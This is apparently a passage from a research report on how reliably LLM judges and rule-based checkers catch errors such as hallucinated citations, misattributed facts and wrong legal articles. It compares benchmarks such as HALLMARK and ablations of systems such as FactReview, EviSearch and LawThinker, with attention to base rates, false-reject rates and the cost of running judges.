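In a list of 1,000 references with 20 false ones, Gemini would catch about 10 false references and flag 49 valid ones. DeepSeek would catch 18 and flag 688. Sonnet would leave the cleanest list, but automatically deleting every reference it flags would also remove 158 valid ones. Gemini has the highest flag precision of the twelve judges but misses more than half of the errors.

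Most judges had trouble with small changes to real papers. The median judge caught 52% of entries with swapped authors and 67% of those with slightly altered titles, but at least 81% of every other main type. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the altered references but only 66% of the fictional ones, which it had written itself. The fictional references were probably harder to catch because they were more convincing, rather than because GPT-5.1 was judging its own writing, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B also had more trouble with them.

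Cheaper judges did much worse. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters flagged more than 95% of all entries, so their high detection rates mean little. An automated search for a better prompt lowered the false-reject rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic, from 46.8% to 22.4% on a separate set of entries, but its detection rate also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. At a 2% base rate, these changes would raise its flag precision from 3.7% to 6.4%, still well below Sonnet's.

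Combining all twelve judges didn't help either. A majority vote caught 77.9% of the false entries and rejected 19.1% of the valid ones, so it was worse than Sonnet alone on both measures. Judges that flagged many entries tended to agree with one another, as did those that flagged few.

Stated confidence can help identify doubtful verdicts, but only for some judge models. DeepSeek-V3.2's median confidence was 95% whether it was right or wrong. For Sonnet, excluding the 10% of entries it was least confident about lowered the false-reject rate from 16.1% to 11.9%.

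### How rare the errors are

The 2% base rate is an assumption, and the true rate in published papers may be much lower. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 papers with hallucinated references at six language-processing conferences. The papers at those conferences contained 741,656 citations. If, for illustration, each affected paper had five hallucinated references, the base rate would be 0.2%, and only about 1 in 53 of Gemini's flags would be right. The search probably missed some cases, so the real rate could be higher.

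References written by a language model contain many more errors. In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 citations that ChatGPT had written from memory and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. At a base rate of 18%, 68% of Gemini's flags would be right, compared with 56% of Sonnet's and 22% of DeepSeek's. A research agent that copies references from pages it has opened should make fewer errors than these models did, so its developer needs to measure the agent's base rate before deciding what to do with flags.

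Kim and colleagues tested four of the LLMs on 341 entries, half of them valid, drawn from the same ChatGPT citations. Sonnet caught 86.5% of the errors and rejected 5.8% of the valid references. It caught 94% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 58% of GPT-4's, because GPT-4 invented fewer papers and more often attached the wrong authors to real ones. This supports the earlier finding that better generators make errors that are harder to detect.

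### A paper missing from one database

Letting the judge search should reduce its dependence on memory. GPT-5.1 could run up to five searches per entry in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, three databases of research papers. With search, its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false-reject rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. At a 2% base rate, flag precision stays at 4.0% because the two increases nearly cancel out, while output precision improves from 99.4% to 99.9% because fewer false references get through.

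The change was larger for Sonnet, which could consult bibtex-updater, the researchers' own rule-based checker. Its detection rate rose from 78.1% to 99.0%, and its false-reject rate rose about 3.4-fold, from 12.7% to 43.1%. At a 2% base rate, its flag precision would fall from 11.2% to 4.5%. The detection and false-reject rates include results from May, which differ from the September results in the table above.

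Kim and colleagues attribute the false rejects to judges that flag an entry as soon as one database has no record of it. This is a poor rule because each database has different gaps. To test the rule without an LLM, they searched the same three databases for every entry, counted a sufficiently similar title as a match, and applied three simple rules to the results. The last column again assumes a base rate of 2%.

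| Flag the entry if it is missing from | False entries caught | False-reject rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one database | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2.3% |
| Most of the databases | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| All three databases | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

Changing the rule cut the false-reject rate about fifteenfold using the same evidence. The strictest rule catches few errors because it flags only missing titles, and the databases still contain a real title when an entry lists the wrong authors. A better checker would flag an entry if every database lacks it, or if a record it finds contradicts the entry's details. The test shows how much damage the "any one database" rule can do, but doesn't prove that the LLMs always followed it.

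False alarms also depend on how well the databases cover the references. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater rejected 47.0% of the valid entries in the main test. On references from ChatGPT, it rejected only 4.5% of the valid ones and caught 97.5% of the false ones. The valid ChatGPT references were all journal articles, which databases tend to index well, while just over half of the valid entries in the main test had no DOI. Across 18 checkers, the average false-reject rate was 32% to 44% for the three conferences whose entries had no DOIs and 9% to 13% for the two whose entries all had DOIs.

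A failed search can also look like a missing paper. In one run of bibtex-updater, at least one lookup failed to finish for 53.7% of the entries. With proper access keys and a slower request rate, this fell to 10.0%. A research agent should therefore record failed searches separately from searches that found nothing, since only the second kind is evidence against a reference.

Giving the judge the checker's findings for every entry, instead of letting it choose whether to request them, had mixed results. GPT-5.1's false-reject rate fell to 14.4%, but it often overruled correct findings. The checker, bibtex-updater, caught 98.5% of entries with swapped authors on its own. GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8% of them with the checker's findings, slightly more than the 44.8% it caught from memory.

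### Papers newer than the judge's training data

A judge that relies only on its training data can't recognize papers published after that data ends. To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues used 300 valid entries for papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 false ones. The table compares false-reject rates on these papers and on the older ones, using May 2026 runs for both.

| Judge | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
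|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

Detection rates rose for most of these judges too, but mainly because they were flagging almost everything unfamiliar. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, rejected 56% of valid papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025. For GPT-5.4, whose data ends in August 2025, the rates were 28% and 57%. A newer model helps, but it will have the same difficulty with papers published after its training data ends.

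The two Claude models did much better. They may have seen many of these papers in training, or they may be more likely to accept papers they don't recognize. To test this, the researchers gave the models the titles and years of 150 valid recent papers and asked for the authors and venues. Opus recalled 29% of the papers and accepted 84% of the rest, which suggests that its low false-reject rate doesn't come mainly from memory. Sonnet accepted 87% of the papers it recalled but only 50% of the others, so memory may explain more of its result. The test can't rule out that a model saw a paper in training but failed to recall its authors.

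Even the Claude models failed on very recent papers. The benchmark includes 35 real preprints from February 2026, and 15 of the 18 checkers rejected every one. On biomedical papers from 2026, eleven LLMs rejected at least 95% of the valid entries. In 89% of these false rejects, the judge gave the date as a reason, for example that 2026 was still in the future. The prompt did not include the current date, so adding it might prevent some of these mistakes. On biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, most judges did at least about as well as on machine-learning papers, so the subject wasn't the main problem.

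Kim and colleagues also tried warning the model in the prompt that its training data has an end date and telling it to answer "uncertain" if it might not know the paper. GPT-5.1 stopped rejecting valid recent papers, but only because it abstained on 94% of recent entries. It also abstained on 53% of older ones. Sonnet was more selective, abstaining on 49% of recent entries and 9% of older ones. Its false-reject rate on the recent entries it still judged fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. With Sonnet as the checker, an agent built to find the latest research would still send about half of its new references to a person.

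### Rules first, then the judge

The researchers' proposed remedy is to use the LLM only where simple rules can't settle the matter. It has four steps:

1. The rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, looks for obvious faults, such as a future year or a DOI that doesn't exist.
2. It searches several databases and picks the closest record, giving 70% of the weight to the title and 30% to the authors.
3. It compares that record with the entry, then marks the entry as verified, hallucinated or uncertain.
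4. An LLM with search tools examines only the uncertain entries.

In the main test, the rules settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and sent the other 237 to Sonnet, which flagged 151, accepted 2 and left 84 undecided. If the undecided entries count as flagged, the system caught 99.0% of the false entries and rejected 3.7% of the valid ones. If 2% of entries were false, about 35% of the system's flags would be correct, compared with 10% for Sonnet working from memory. On a second set of 831 entries, the system caught the same share of false entries and rejected 5.8% of the valid ones.

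Judging by the published counts, Sonnet appears to have contributed very little to this result. It accepted only 2 of the 237 uncertain entries, so flagging all 237 without running it would have raised the false-reject rate to at most 4.1%. Nearly all the uncertain entries in this test were false. In an ordinary reference list, most entries that the rules can't settle would probably be genuine papers with poor database records, and the judge would have to tell them apart from the false ones.

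A test on biomedical references from 2021 to 2023 comes closer to that situation. The rules left 71% of the 152 valid entries undecided. With Sonnet as the second stage, the system gave a verdict on every valid entry, wrongly rejecting 18.9% of them, and caught 97.5% of the false entries. The judge was clearly useful, since flagging everything the rules left undecided would have rejected most of the valid references. But if 2% of references were false, only 9.5% of those the system flagged would actually be false.

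Kim and colleagues call the results of the main test an upper bound because they developed the checker, bibtex-updater, alongside the benchmark. Some of the error types correspond directly to steps in the checker. The valid entries also favour it, since the researchers included only papers they could confirm in databases. However, the checker doesn't simply reproduce the benchmark's labels, as it accepted 40 of the 52 real papers that the benchmark had originally labelled as hallucinated. The exact figures are less convincing than the two-stage design itself, because nobody has yet tested the design with an independently developed first stage.

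### One judge, different prompts and different months

The false-reject rates in the main table come from one prompt. The researchers tried four prompts with four models on 150 entries, and the wording changed the rates by as much as 37 points. A shorter prompt reduced GPT-5.1's false-reject rate from 58.0% to 21.2%, but also reduced its detection rate from 91.4% to 72.0%. A prompt that encouraged Sonnet to say "uncertain" cut its false-reject rate from 12.1% to 1.5% and its detection rate from 90.9% to 66.7%. At a 2% base rate, nearly half of Sonnet's flags would be correct. But the 1.5% represents only one wrongly rejected entry, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

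The models' ranking hardly changed between prompts. This makes the benchmark more reliable for choosing a judge than for predicting how many false alarms it will produce. It also means the "1 in 6" in the main table isn't a limit on what an LLM can achieve.

Results can also change when the developer changes nothing. The researchers tested both Claude models in May and again in September 2026, using the same model names, prompt, entries and settings.

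| Judge and month | False entries caught | False-reject rate | Flag precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, May | 78.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6, September | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| Opus 4.7, May | 75.2% | 7.2% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.7, September | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |

Both models became more likely to flag entries. Opus's false-reject rate more than doubled, so its flag precision fell from slightly above Gemini's to well below it. The cause is unknown. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to model providers, so the change could have happened at OpenRouter or at Anthropic.

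This drift is a problem for any pipeline that sets a threshold once and keeps using it, including one that uses the calibrated thresholds of Badshah and colleagues. A developer can detect drift by regularly running the judge on a fixed set of labelled references.

### What counts as a hallucinated citation

Four of the error types in *HALLMARK* are inaccurate citations of real papers, which a reader can still find: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as a conference paper, an incomplete author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and date. These types make up about a quarter of the false entries.

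Kim and colleagues therefore scored the systems in three ways on the second set of entries. The scores in the table are Matthews correlation coefficients, which combine all four outcomes of a check into one number. A perfect checker scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.

| Treatment of the four disputed types | Rules, then Sonnet | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as hallucinations | 0.941 | 0.738 |
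| Leave them out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count them as valid | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The two-stage system leads under the first two definitions but falls slightly behind under the third, because it flags nearly all entries of these types. Sixteen of the 20 systems change rank between the first and third definitions.

The dispute probably extends beyond these four types. The researchers describe the other ten as references to works that don't exist, but they created several by changing one detail in the citation of a real paper. An entry with a real title and the wrong authors still leads a reader to a real paper. Some of the "near-miss" titles differ from the original only by a hyphen or a British spelling, which most readers would call a typing error.

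The machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR also differ on what counts as a hallucinated reference. ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title, and they explicitly exclude references with swapped authors. ICLR also included references with severely wrong details.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 differ from this one mainly in where their errors come from and which verdicts they allow. *CiteAudit* (2026) combines hallucinated citations reported on OpenReview, a public peer-review site, with references that its researchers altered. *MuninAI* (2026) reports 6,475 real and 2,967 fabricated citations, so about 31% are false, compared with 59% in *HALLMARK*. Both shares are far above any realistic rate for published papers, so flag precision measured directly on *MuninAI* or *HALLMARK* would be much too optimistic.

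According to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), *CiteAudit* scores only two verdicts, which forces every reference with a minor mistake into one group or the other. The paper's newer benchmark uses three classes and records which detail is wrong. It has 2,450 synthetic citations and 957 real ones, while *HALLMARK* has only 108 real ones. However, 807 of the 957 come from papers that ICLR rejected for fabricated references, and these can't show how often a checker would wrongly flag an ordinary paper.

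## The same pipeline run with and without a judge

A benchmark such as *HALLMARK* measures how well a judge sorts prepared cases, but a developer also needs to know how much the judge improves a particular pipeline. The most direct way to find out is an ablation, in which researchers run the pipeline with and without the judge and keep everything else the same. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the judge.

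Comparing two complete systems can overstate how much a final check improves precision. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads public reports on malware and names the attack techniques in them, using the labels of a standard catalogue called ATT&CK. On 55 reports, its macro precision (the average of the precision on each report) was 0.384, compared with 0.191 for a plain retrieval system using the same model, GPT-4o. Only the new system has a final check. When the researchers removed just that check, precision fell to 0.366, so the check explains less than a tenth of the difference between the systems.

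This ablation applied the check to answers the system had already produced, so random variation in the generator couldn't affect the comparison. That isn't possible when the judge's feedback changes what the generator does next. Researchers then have to run the whole system many times, because a few runs can mislead them. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a pilot study with three runs of each version. If two versions perform equally well, every run of one will still score above every run of the other in one such comparison out of ten.

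### A judge switched on and off

Moutesidis studied an agent that tests the security of practice software. Its checking step resembles the one in a research pipeline, although the task is not retrieval. The agent proposes findings with captured evidence, a second model reviews each finding against that evidence, and ordinary code applies the verdict. After the pilot, Moutesidis preregistered the hypotheses and statistical tests for a larger ablation. The agent ran ten times with the checking step and ten times without it, in random order and with no memory of earlier runs. The table gives the median run.

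| | With the judge | Without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Findings removed before the report | 2 | 0 |
| Findings reported | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Precision | 0.471 | 0.353 |
| Recall, from a list of 20 known problems | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The gain in precision is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0087), although the worst run with the judge (0.294) was less precise than the best run without it (0.476). Recall didn't differ significantly, but 20 runs are too few to show that the judge doesn't reduce recall.

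The precision figures rely on labels from another model in the agent's own family, which was not told which version had produced each finding. A planned human check was still pending. If the labelling model shares weaknesses with the judge, it will count some of the judge's false accepts as correct. The pilot's labels were unreliable at first because the labelling model was given only a summary of each finding's evidence. It marked findings false when the proof was stored elsewhere, which made the complete system look like the worst version.

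A second preregistered experiment separated the judge from the coded rules around it. These rules cap a finding's severity rating, can mark a finding as false, and determine which of the judge's changes take effect. Moutesidis ran each of four versions ten times, five on each of two practice applications. The first two columns of figures combine both applications, and the last column covers only the first application.

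| Version | False findings removed | True findings lost | Median precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.400 |
| Coded rules only | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Judge only | 17.5% | 1.1% | 0.444 |
| Both | 22.6% | 6.2% | 0.500 |

The coded rules removed no false findings in the 40 runs. The few removals in the "neither" version came from simple text filters that were always on. The judge did nearly all the filtering, but it accepted about four in five false findings. Its likelihood ratio was about 1.2 with or without the rules, so in a pipeline where 90% of findings are correct, it would raise precision from 90% to only about 92%.

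The rates imply that the full version removed 14 false findings and five true ones, while the judge alone removed ten false and one true. These counts are too small to show that the rules caused the extra losses. Moutesidis had required the full version to keep at least 90% of the true findings at 95% confidence. It kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but the lower confidence limit was 87.5%, so it missed the requirement. In one of the five losses, the system had masked sensitive text that the judge needed to quote before it could accept the finding.

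On the second application, nearly all findings were true in every version, so the judge had almost nothing to improve.

### Coded rules against LLM decisions

Coded rules did much better in a system for checking claims in research papers. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 300 papers, some of them AI-generated. An LLM extracts the claims, and separate LLM checks compare them with the literature, derivations, code and experimental design. Each check reports whether its evidence is enough to support the claim. A program then counts the results and labels the claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

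In the standard setting, the program accepts a claim only if at least two-thirds of the relevant checks, rounded up, found enough support and no contradiction remains. A claim with three relevant checks needs two favourable results, and a claim with four needs three. The lenient setting requires only one favourable result.

To test the program, the researchers replaced it with an LLM that received the same evidence, the same results from the checks and the complete written rules. In the table, a false accept is a flawed or questionable claim that the system labelled supported. Retained recall is what Yue and colleagues call "coverage". The precision figures follow from the two error rates they report. In the test, 43% of the claims with a clear label were flawed or questionable, while the last column assumes 10%.

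| Final decision | False-accept rate | Retained recall | Output precision in the test | Output precision at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, two-thirds of checks | 6.8% | 77.6% | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Program, one check | 10.4% | 84.7% | 91.5% | 98.7% |
| LLM with the written rules | 12.4% | 80.9% | 89.6% | 98.3% |

The LLM accepted nearly twice as many bad claims as the standard program. Leniency may explain part of the difference, since the LLM also kept more of the good claims, but it can't explain all of it. The lenient program, which only counted the checks, accepted fewer bad claims and kept more good ones than the LLM, which could read all the evidence.

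The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The precision calculation leaves out claims that the annotators could not settle, and some of these may have been accepted too. Two annotators working independently gave the same label to 82.6% of claims in a sample. The system's own pipeline also proposed the initial list of claims, which the annotators then corrected. This could favour the system over its rivals, but not one version of the system over another.

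This result is consistent with the security experiment because the rules in the two systems had different information. The program in *FactReview* combines assessments from LLMs that have read the evidence. Without the judge, the security agent's rules had no comparable assessment to use. In both systems, an LLM was useful for interpreting evidence, and code was useful for applying a policy consistently. The citation checker in *HALLMARK* instead applies rules first and uses an LLM only for the entries the rules can't settle.

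The final check in *MEVINCE* is also code. An LLM first reads the evidence for each possible technique and accepts the technique, rejects it or abstains. The code then tests whether the cited passage describes something the malware did, rather than background or advice, and whether it fits the technique's profile. In one case, a report described the theft of data but not how the attackers transferred it. The LLM still chose a technique defined by the transfer method, and the code removed it.

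Overall, the check removed 25 false assignments and three correct ones, leaving 438. Macro recall fell only from 0.308 to 0.302. Flag precision was 89%, but about 63% of the LLM's assignments were wrong to begin with, so deleting 28 at random would have removed about 18 wrong ones. The rules caught only about one in twelve of the wrong assignments.

Both figures depend on incomplete labels. The catalogue doesn't list every technique each report describes, so some of the 25 assignments counted as false may have been right. These 55 reports were also used in designing the system, so its accuracy on new reports may be lower.

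### The missing comparison with a confidence threshold

The ablations of the malware and security systems compare results with and without a check. They don't show whether a simple cut-off on the generator's confidence would have worked as well as the check.

A developer can test with little effort whether the judge does better than a cut-off based on the generator's confidence. If the judge rejects 28 of 466 findings, the developer ranks them all by confidence, deletes the lowest 28 and counts how many were wrong. To match the check in the malware system, 25 of the 28 deleted findings would have to be wrong. The cut-off might fall well short, since Gorbett and Jana found that a generator's own uncertainty was only slightly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. But if it came close, the judge would add little except an explanation of each rejection.

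The lenient and standard settings in *FactReview* are also a kind of threshold, based on the number of favourable checks instead of the generator's confidence. Switching between them changes both error rates without new model calls, so a developer should try several thresholds before adding another judge.

### The base rate and the quality of the generator

When Yue and colleagues removed the check on experimental design, the false-accept rate rose from 6.8% to 12.7%, but retained recall also rose, from 77.6% to 80.2%. On the test papers, the check prevented about 180 false accepts but also rejected about 105 correct claims.

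If 10% of the claims were wrong, the same check would keep about six wrong claims per 1,000 from being accepted, but it would also remove 23 correct ones. It removes more wrong claims than correct ones only if at least 31% of the claims are wrong. Below that level, a person should review the claims it removes.

Running a paper's code worked better. For the 28 papers with code, it reduced the false-accept rate from 8.0% to 6.5% and raised retained recall from 76.8% to 80.0%. New evidence can improve both rates, whereas a stricter standard usually improves one and worsens the other. The gain was small in absolute terms, about eight fewer false accepts and 22 more correct claims, partly because the code produced a usable result for only eight of the 28 papers.

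The generator's quality mattered similarly in *DTScribe*, by Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026). This system reads a paper about a digital twin, a computer model that exchanges data with a physical object, and describes 21 of the twin's characteristics. The judge reads the whole paper and scores each description from 1 to 5. If a description scores below 4, the system sends it back to the generator, with up to two retries.

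The researchers tested six generators with 3 to 120 billion parameters on five papers, running each version 25 times. They also tried giving the generator only selected passages instead of the whole paper. Averaging their published results by group gives:

| Generator and input | Accuracy without the judge | Accuracy with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three smaller models, whole paper | 81.9% | 84.6% |
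| Three larger models, whole paper | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| All six models, selected passages | 68.8% | 76.4% |

With the whole paper as input, the judge raised average accuracy by 1.8 points. It helped smaller models more than larger ones, and helped most when the generator had poor input. But generators with poor input and a judge still did much worse than generators with the whole paper and no judge. A developer with a weak pipeline should therefore improve retrieval before adding a judge.

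Accuracy here measures only whether the system was right about whether the paper covers a characteristic, so a false description of a characteristic the paper covers still counts as correct. The measure also combines missed characteristics with invented ones, so it can't give separate figures for precision and recall. The reference labels are the majority view of the three researchers, who agreed well but not perfectly.

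### What a judge costs to run

In *DTScribe*, the judge increased the average running time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds. Most of the original time went to a later step, so the extraction step alone took about ten times as long. With selected passages, where more descriptions probably needed another attempt, the total rose from under 7 minutes to over 47 minutes. These times come from parallel runs on a hosted service and are more useful as ratios than as predictions for another machine.

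The judge, with 358 billion parameters, was also about three times the size of the largest generator. Using a better generator raised accuracy with less compute than adding the judge. The 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20b averaged 89.7% without a judge, while none of the three smaller models exceeded 85.4% with one. Fiter and colleagues recommend leaving the judge out when speed matters.

They had more success with a coded checker in the later step, which turns the descriptions into a formal model. The checker detects faults such as a reference to an undefined item and inserts an exact error message beside the faulty line, which the generator tries to repair. With up to four repairs, the share of gpt-oss-20b's formal models that passed rose by an average of 39.6 percentage points. This result isn't directly comparable with the judge's, because a formal model can pass every test and still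 describe the system falsely. But it does show that specific, reliable error messages can greatly help a generator that can act on them.

The paper-checking system cost an average of $3.20 per paper in model calls. Comparing claims with the literature was the largest part, at $1.17. The checks on theory and experimental design together cost $0.83, so the design check cost at most about $1.40 per false accept it prevented. Papers with at least one completed experiment averaged $14.40, including $10.30 for computing.

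These amounts are small compared with the cost of a reviewer's time. In a study with ten student reviewers and 36 papers, reviews averaged 24.8 minutes with the system's report and 95.6 minutes without help. With the report, the reviewers also found more problems, 9.4 per paper instead of 5.6. The times don't include producing the reports, which the researchers prepared in advance.

Checks written in code add almost nothing to these costs, so even a small gain in precision can justify one. The malware system, for example, uses about 50,000 tokens per report for extraction and mapping, and its final check makes no further model calls.

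### When the agent stores a false accept

A false accept can do more damage if the agent saves the output and retrieves it later. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web agent that filters a table, edits the first row and succeeds. If the agent stores "edit the first row" as a general lesson, it will change the wrong row when a later table has a different order.

Even a small share of wrong findings in an agent's memory can affect many tasks. In the worked example from the start of the report, 3.4% of the findings that pass the judge are wrong. If an agent stores all the accepted findings and retrieves five at random for each new task, about 16% of tasks will include at least one wrong finding. A later judge may then treat that finding as support for a new claim.

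The judge in *MemGuard* scores each completed task on four criteria: whether the agent finished the task, whether the evidence is consistent, whether its actions worked, and whether the lesson applies more generally. It uses the probability p(v) that the model assigns to each score v from 1 to 5:

criterion score = sum of p(v) × (v − 1)/4

The reward is the average of the four criterion scores. The system makes a memory active only if the reward is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence score is at least 0.60. It rejects the rest, holds them as provisional, or stores them as warnings about what to avoid.

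A weakness of averaging is that a memory with perfect scores on three criteria and zero for general usefulness gets a reward of 0.75, which is above the threshold. The confidence requirement may still stop it. The system also measures disagreement among the criteria and, if its uncertainty is high enough, runs the judge again with prompts that focus on evidence and risk. Han's argument about correlated errors applies to these repeated checks because the same judge makes them.

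This system keeps the judge's scores after accepting a memory, whereas an ordinary filter discards them. It later uses the scores to rank memories for retrieval, settle conflicts and decide what to archive, so a memory that barely passed has less influence than one with strong support.

Wang and colleagues compared this design with a version that used the judge only as an entry filter. They tested four models on four benchmarks of web, terminal and software tasks. In most of the 16 combinations, the entry filter alone did better than ReasoningBank, the strongest of the earlier memory methods in the test. The full system did better than both in all 16. It gained up to 7.9 percentage points over ReasoningBank on web tasks and 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and software tasks. These figures measure how often the agent completed a task or a step of one, not how many false memories each version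 stored.

Keeping the score doesn't help if the judge gave a false finding a high score, because the finding keeps its high rank. A research agent should therefore also store the source passage with each finding, so that a later judge can check the finding against the source instead of relying on the earlier score.

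## Clinical and legal research agents compared: does a checking step help?

Many papers compare two different systems instead of the same system with and without a judge. The effects of other differences, such as search tools or prompts, can then be mistaken for the judge's effect, as with the malware system.

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads published reports of prostate-cancer trials and fills in 133 fields for each, such as patient characteristics and side effects. It scored 91.70% for accuracy, 2.69 points more than the same model reading the report in a single pass. But one of the system's own agents, working alone and without any check, scored 92.27%, so the gain over the single pass doesn't show that the checks helped.

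### Two agents and a second reading

EviSearch processes the fields in batches of up to 15:

1. The PDF Query Agent receives the whole report, both as text and as page images, and fills in the batch in one reply.
2. The Search Agent starts with no document. It searches the report's text and reads the pages it finds, but it can't see figures.
3. A Reconciliation Agent fills in the same fields itself before it sees the other two sets of answers. It then compares all three and chooses the final values.
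4. The judge, which the paper calls an attribution verifier, reads the cited page and works out its own answer for the field. Only then does it compare this answer with the proposed value.

The order in the last step matters because a number can appear on the page and still belong to a different field, as with the misattributed numbers in AI-written papers. If the second reading doesn't confirm a value, the system normally keeps it, marks it and sends it to a person.

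| System | Accuracy | Stated values confirmed by the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 89.01% | No second reading |
| PDF Query Agent alone | 89.71% | No second reading |
| Search Agent alone | 92.27% | No second reading |
| Better of the two agents' answers for every field | 93.21% | No second reading |
| Full system | 91.70% | 98.9% |
| Full system, after human review of 15.6% of fields | 95.22% | 98.9% |

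The fourth row is hypothetical because it requires knowing which agent is right. A perfect judge choosing between the two agents would beat the Search Agent by less than one point.

Claude Opus 5 scored each field against reference values from clinicians and could give partial credit. The test covered one disease, so accuracy may differ for other kinds of trial.

### What the second reading buys

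The 98.9% figure doesn't show how many values are correct, because Qwen3.6-27B fills every role in the system and the judge can make the same mistakes as the agents about what a field means. The figure also leaves out empty fields, which have no value to confirm.

The second reading had almost no effect on accuracy. Ahuja and colleagues found that the judge's objections led the system to correct 0.38% of fields and introduce errors in 0.34%. A stricter version, which kept only confirmed values, corrected 0.26% and introduced errors in 0.34%. Of the values it dropped, 53% were correct, so its flag precision was 47%, about the same as in the cardiology study. The judge often missed values that were in the report. A citation checker can make a similar mistake when it treats a paper's absence from one database as proof that the paper doesn't exist.

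The checking step mainly makes the results easier for people to check. Both agents already cited a page for nearly every value, but nothing had confirmed those citations. A fresh second reading of the page adds a supporting quotation and records whether the two readings gave the same value. The interface then highlights the relevant part of the page, so a reviewer doesn't have to search the report.

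### Sending doubtful fields to people

EviSearch sends a field to a person if the two extraction agents disagree or the second reading doesn't confirm the value. Disagreement must account for nearly all of these cases, since only 1.1% of stated values went unconfirmed.

For a report with 133 fields, the queue would contain about 21, about six of them with errors. Another eight or so errors would remain outside it. Rejecting every queued field would give a false-accept rate of 60% and a false-reject rate of about 13%. The queue is useful only if somebody reviews it, because deleting the queued fields would remove almost three correct ones for every wrong one.

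Ahuja and colleagues also calculated what would happen if reviewers went on to the fields that both agents had left empty. Accuracy would reach 98.04% after review of 63.4% of all fields. The differences between these figures show where the system lost its 8.3 points of accuracy:

| Fields | Share of all fields | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first queue | 15.6% | 3.5 points | 42% |
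| Left empty by both agents | 47.8% | 2.8 points | 34% |
| Same value from both agents, confirmed by the judge | 36.6% | 2.0 points | 24% |

The last row contains the shared errors, which passed two extraction agents and the judge. A few may be mistakes in the reference values, since an audit found that 0.8% of those values contradicted the page they cited.

Accuracy would reach 95.22% only if reviewers fixed every error in the queue, which real reviewers wouldn't do. The paper compares this result with reviewing the same number of the Search Agent's fields at random, which would give 93.47%. A fairer comparison would apply the disagreement queue to the Search Agent's answers. If the queue contained the same share of that agent's errors, accuracy would reach about 95.5% without reconciliation or a second reading. Running two different agents and comparing their answers may therefore provide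 most of the benefit.

### What LawThinker checks

In law, a correct conclusion can rest on the wrong rule. *LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who learns that he isn't a child's father and asks whether he can reclaim the support he paid. A model correctly answered yes but cited Article 985 of China's Civil Code instead of Article 122. An LLM judge that compared only the final answer with a reference would have accepted the answer.

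LawThinker, their agent for Chinese legal work, therefore runs a judge after every search. The judge can choose among several checks:

- It can look up a cited article in a database of 55,347 legal provisions, to confirm that the article exists and to read its full text.
- It can ask an LLM whether the article applies to the facts of the case.
- It can test whether a criminal charge matches the article cited for it.
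- It can check the order of steps in a simulated trial, or the format of a legal document.

The judge uses the same model as the agent, with a separate prompt. The lookup gives the judge evidence that the model can't invent, but deciding whether an article fits the facts still depends on the model's own judgement. Every search triggers the judge, but its verdict is only advice, and the agent decides whether to continue, revise its reasoning or search again.

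When Yang and colleagues removed the judge from LawThinker, performance fell in all six of their test scenarios. They also compared LawThinker with Search-o1, an agent with the same underlying model and search tools but no separate judge.

| Measure (0–100) | Search-o1 | LawThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Format of complaints | 53.3 | 87.7 |
| Format of defence documents | 42.7 | 81.4 |
| Steps completed in civil trials | 40.6 | 50.3 |
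| Steps completed in criminal trials | 28.9 | 41.5 |
| Correct criminal charge | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Laws cited in civil judgments | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Laws cited in criminal judgments | 39.5 | 40.4 |

LawThinker improved most on format and trial steps, where the correct result is a known list. It barely improved on choosing the right law, although two of its checks address that choice. LawThinker also stores facts and verified laws in memory, so even the larger gains may not come entirely from the judge.

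### Errors of law and errors of process

*LexAgentHallu* later tested LawThinker independently. In this benchmark, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sort errors into two levels:

- Substantive errors concern the law and the facts. The agent might invent an article, omit a decisive exception, give the wrong deadline for an appeal or confuse the parties.
- Process errors concern how the agent works. It might contradict itself, forget the question, misread a search result or call the wrong tool.

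Mistakes about court procedure count as substantive errors because they are mistakes about the law. LawThinker's check of trial steps therefore targets the first level, substantive errors, even though its developers call it a procedural check. The benchmark uses "hallucination" more broadly than usual, since a redundant tool call can count as one.

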